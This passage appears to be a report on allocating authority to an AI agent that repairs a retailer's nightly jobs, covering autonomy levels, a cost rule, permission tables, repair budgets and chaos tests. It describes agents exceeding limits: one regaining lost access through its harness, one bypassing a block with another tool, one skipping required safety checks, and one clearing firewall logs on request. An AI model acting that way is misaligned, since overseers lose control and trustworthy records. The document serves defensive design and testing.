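| Lowest | Operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Observe | Does the task |
| Second | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Propose actions | Starts each action |
| Third | Consultant, who gives advice while the agent leads | Act after approval | Approves every material action |
| Fourth | Approver, who removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Act alone within limits | Takes over when the agent asks |
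| Highest | Observer, who can only watch or press an off switch | Also delegate to other agents | Hears afterwards; software puts the system into a tested safe state |

The rows don't match exactly. An agent that needs approval for every restart is on the third level in the last two columns, but Feng and colleagues would put it lower because it consults its user before every action. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy.

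Hsu and colleagues argue that if engineers approve everything by reflex, an agent belongs on the fourth level, even if its software asks before every change. The team can check for this by measuring how long engineers spend on each proposal and how often they edit or reject one. Hsu and colleagues also argue that an agent that works alone but falls back to a tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on a distracted person.

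A single level of authority is too coarse for repair, because it may be right to let an agent change the jobs freely but not the log that records its commands. Hsu and colleagues therefore also state which of 12 classes of action an agent may take, from reading data to creating other agents. They rate changes to permissions and infrastructure "irreversible and risk-amplifying".

### A rule for ordinary repairs

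For an ordinary repair, the team can compare the likely harm of acting at once with the cost of waiting for a person. The agent should act without asking when

(1 − p)H < B·w

Here p is the chance that the repair is right, H is the harm if it is wrong, B is what the fault costs per minute, and w is the number of minutes a person takes to respond. Suppose the fault costs $100 a minute and an engineer responds in 15 minutes:

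| Repair | Chance it is right | Harm if wrong | Expected harm | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a job | 0.9 | $500 | $50 | $1,500 | Act |
| Delete an environment | 0.9 | $2 million | $200,000 | $1,500 | Ask |

At these prices, it would be worth waiting up to 33 hours for someone to check the deletion. Deleting without asking would be justified only if the agent were right more than 99.92 per cent of the time, and the team would need to see about 4,000 deletions without a mistake to be confident of that.

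The rule is too generous to cheap repairs that are unlikely to work. It would allow the $500 restart even if the restart had no chance of fixing the job. Acting at once saves the wait only when the repair works, so a better version is

(1 − p)H < p·B·w

The restart now needs at least a 25 per cent chance of working. The results for the two examples in the table don't change.

Both versions assume that the engineer approves every right repair and blocks every wrong one. If the engineer catches only a share c of the wrong ones, asking prevents less harm, and the left side of the rule becomes (1 − p)cH. In the simple version, the largest harm the agent may risk without asking is $15,000 if the engineer catches every mistake and $25,000 if the engineer catches 60 per cent of them. If the engineer catches none, the rule sets no limit, because asking delays the repair without preventing any harm.

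That doesn't make the deletion safe. It means review no longer protects the company, so it should improve the review or block the action. A fixed ceiling on H would keep a reviewer's carelessness from becoming a reason to give the agent more power.

The team should estimate p by counting how often each type of repair has worked. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own confidence, since the agents that Luo and colleagues studied often missed their own mistakes.

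Microsoft is building a guard that does a similar calculation outside the agent. It scores each proposed action on what the action does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. The operation and its target largely determine H, and the evidence affects p. The guard might let an agent restart an unresponsive test machine, but make the same command wait for a person if it affected a critical database. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

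### Why the rule can't settle monitor repair

The rule depends on figures that a team can check. The team can get them for the jobs, because a customer who receives two invoices will complain whatever the agent reports. Figures for the command log would be harder to check, because much of the evidence would have to come from the log itself.

Suppose the agent repairs the log 100 times, and five of those repairs lose entries. The team checks the log for signs of trouble, finds none and concludes that p is 1. The calculated expected harm is then zero, so the rule lets the agent repair the log without asking, whatever value is assigned to the missing entries.

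The harm is no easier to estimate. Losing ten minutes of the log does almost no harm if the agent was idle, but it could do a lot if the agent was altering invoices, and the team may never find out which it was. The team also can't easily put a price on each minute without the log. The rule may favour a quick repair by the agent if the team uses the cost of jobs delayed while the agent is stopped, but it favours waiting if the team counts only losses that customers notice.

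A second log on another machine would let the team find missing entries by comparing the two, but only if the agent can't alter both. The team therefore has to decide, before it has the figures, who may change a monitor, and it should base that decision on whose conduct the monitor checks.

### An allocation for the nightly jobs

The retailer could divide authority as follows. "Free" means the agent acts and reports afterwards, and "ask" means it acts after an engineer approves. "Request" means it can ask a separate program to act, and "person" means an engineer does the work.

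| Target | Read | Restart unchanged | Reconfigure | Replace | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Free | Free | Free within set limits | Ask | Person |
| Watcher | Free | Request | Ask | Ask | Person |
| Harness | Instructions and tools only | Request | Ask, but never permissions | Person | Person |
| Command log | Entries only | Request | Person | Person | Person |
| Stop control | Status only | Request | Person | Person | Person |

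A stop order overrides every "free" and "request" in the table, so the agent can't restart a job that an engineer has stopped.

**Jobs.** The agent can restart jobs, because a restart uses few resources and the retailer can see the damage if one goes wrong. However, it should not restart the invoicing job until the retailer has made sure that a second run skips invoices it has already sent. The agent can also adjust a job within limits, for example by raising its memory to no more than 8 gigabytes, because the old value is easy to restore.

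Replacement needs approval because it removes something that at least partly works before anyone knows whether the new version works. In an early test by Yang and colleagues, agents using GPT-4-generation models succeeded more often when they changed a machine in place than when they had to destroy and recreate it. Only a person should delete resources, and Takayama reports that AWS's agent refuses to do so even with approval, because AWS wants operators to delete them with their own credentials.

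**Watcher.** An agent that misunderstands a job could repeat the mistake when repairing the watcher, so a separate program restarts the watcher with its original settings. An engineer should approve any new time limit after looking at the job's own records. If the team starts using the watcher's figures to judge the agent, the watcher should get the same protection as the command log.

An agent's test results apply only to the harness it was tested with. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. Under their proposal, a new tool or working environment would invalidate the certificate, so an agent could lose it every time it rewrote its own tools. The agent can suggest a better instruction, but the team should test the new version before the agent uses it.

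The six agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and they want a person to review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. Their example is an agent that installs security updates and has wide access to a company's files. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. The retailer's agent can read the command log's entries to help diagnose faults, but it doesn't need to read the code that determines what the log records.

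When an agent finds a fault in its stop control, it should report the fault, as the 2015 account of corrigibility allows, and a separate program should restore the approved version. A mistaken change to the control could go unnoticed for months because nobody uses it until something has gone wrong. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, which sets out requirements for the Australian government, calls for kill switches and a way to return to the last known safe state. An engineer should be responsible for both, because an agent that chose the safe state could choose one in which it was still running.

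### Limits across a whole night

The decision rule applies to one repair at a time, so it could allow a hundred restarts that each look reasonable. A repair budget limits the total potential loss. Suppose the retailer is willing to lose at most $5,000 in a night to unattended repairs. If a wrong restart can cost $500, the agent can make ten restarts. After that, it can only propose repairs until an engineer renews the budget. The limit works even if the team has overestimated how often the agent is right, because it is based on the harm a wrong repair can do.

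The program that keeps the budget should run outside the agent and count effects instead of commands. If it counted commands, the agent could delete a job and create it again without using up a restart. Microsoft recently found a gap of this kind, in which an agent could carry out a blocked action with a different tool.

The agent should also stop after two failed repairs of the same fault. Suppose it misdiagnoses 5 per cent of faults and always fails to repair them, but each repair of a correctly diagnosed fault works 95 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of first attempts would then succeed.

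| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the diagnosis is wrong | Chance that another attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 51% | 46% |
| 2 | 95% | 4% |

A second attempt is still reasonable for a simple restart, which is worth trying if it has at least a 25 per cent chance of working. A third attempt is reasonable only if someone has found new evidence about the cause.

Finally, no agent should be able to widen its own permissions. The six agencies recommend this ban, and Microsoft applies it to agents that several people share. The environment may narrow the requester's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Otherwise, a junior employee could get the agent to make a change they have no right to make.

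Agents can widen their permissions without bad intent. In an early test, Microsoft's agent lost its temporary access to a service, worked out from its harness how to get more, and asked a researcher to complete the login. Microsoft has since moved the harness where the agent can't reach it, so the retailer's agent may read its instructions but not the code that controls its access.

The ban on agents expanding their own permissions must also cover indirect routes. AWS's agent won't start a program that runs with another role's permissions, since that could extend what the agent can do. Microsoft's documentation says its agent can assign roles if its identity allows it, so customers have to withhold that permission themselves. Creating a second agent with wider access would also extend the first agent's reach.

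### Breaking each part on purpose

The retailer can test these boundaries with a script that uses the agent's credentials to attempt every forbidden action in the table, by every route the team can think of, and confirms that the system refuses each one. The script doesn't need an AI model, so the retailer can run it on a test copy of the system after every change to the permissions.

The team can't use the script to predict how the agent will behave when something fails, so they have to cause failures on purpose. This practice is called chaos testing, and the six agencies recommend it for agents.

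| What the team does in the test copy | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Kills the invoicing job halfway through | The agent restarts it, and every order has exactly one invoice |
| Sets the watcher's time limit too short | The agent proposes a new limit but doesn't change it |
| Lets one of the agent's credentials expire | The agent reports this and doesn't look for another |
| Hangs the command log | The agent makes no changes until a separate program has restored the log |
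| Hangs the stop program during a repair | The agent reports the fault, finishes or reverses the repair, and stops |
| Cuts off the measurements during a safety check | The agent stops and calls an engineer |

Microsoft's agent met the last of these conditions in real use. Its instructions required five checks before it shut down a virtual machine. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut the machine down, so a test of permissions alone would not have found the problem.

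The team should also cause two failures at once, because a job and the log can fail together. The six failures in the table make 15 pairs, so trying one pair a week would take less than four months.

Practice faults can also help a team choose the agent's level of autonomy. In what Feng and colleagues call an assisted evaluation, the agent first works alone, then gets increasing help from a person until it reaches a target. Suppose the retailer wants 95 of 100 practice faults repaired. If the agent repairs 80 alone and 96 when an engineer can reject its repairs, it isn't ready to work without approval. This evaluation measures only success, so the team should also record the damage from failed repairs.

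### Objections and replies

Some outages cost far more than $100 a minute. At $10,000 a minute, a 15-minute wait costs $150,000, and an agent with a 90 per cent chance of being right could risk up to $1.35 million of harm under the better version of the rule. Supporters of broad authority could fairly say that a company following the table would lose money while it waits for approval.

But very expensive outages are often unusual, and agents do worst on unfamiliar faults. If the chance of a correct repair drops to 30 per cent, the acceptable harm falls to about $64,000. The company can also keep an engineer ready to respond within two minutes, or decide in advance which emergency actions the agent may take, such as moving traffic to healthy machines.

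Another objection, that better models will soon make the table out of date, is partly right. As its record improves, the team should widen the agent's limits on the jobs and perhaps let it adjust the watcher. But Microsoft, which wants agents to do more alone, expects better models to make fewer mistakes without reducing the damage from each one. The team also learns little from a better record on the jobs about the agent's reliability with the log, because it can't observe the agent's mistakes there in the same way.

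Engineers can be poor reviewers, and a tired one may understand a fault less well than the agent does. That is a good reason to let the agent repair the jobs within limits and rely on a tested way to recover. The engineer's main advantage in reviewing changes to the log and the stop control is independence from the agent, which doesn't require greater skill. These settings should also change rarely, so an engineer can take an hour over each decision without delaying the nightly work.

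The tests by Tian and colleagues, in which several agents left users worse off, are a strong argument against giving an agent an open command line. People who think agents should only propose repairs can also cite these tests, but the agents in them had much more freedom than the table allows. The only changes the retailer's agent can make without asking are restarts and small adjustments to jobs.

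A retailer with no record of its agent's repairs should still begin by having the agent propose every repair for approval. It could then let the agent make one type of repair at a time without approval, starting with restarts of the stock job, because running that job twice does the least harm. The six agencies advise operators to reduce an agent's autonomy when it fails, so before each step the retailer should decide how many bad repairs would lead it to withdraw the new permission.
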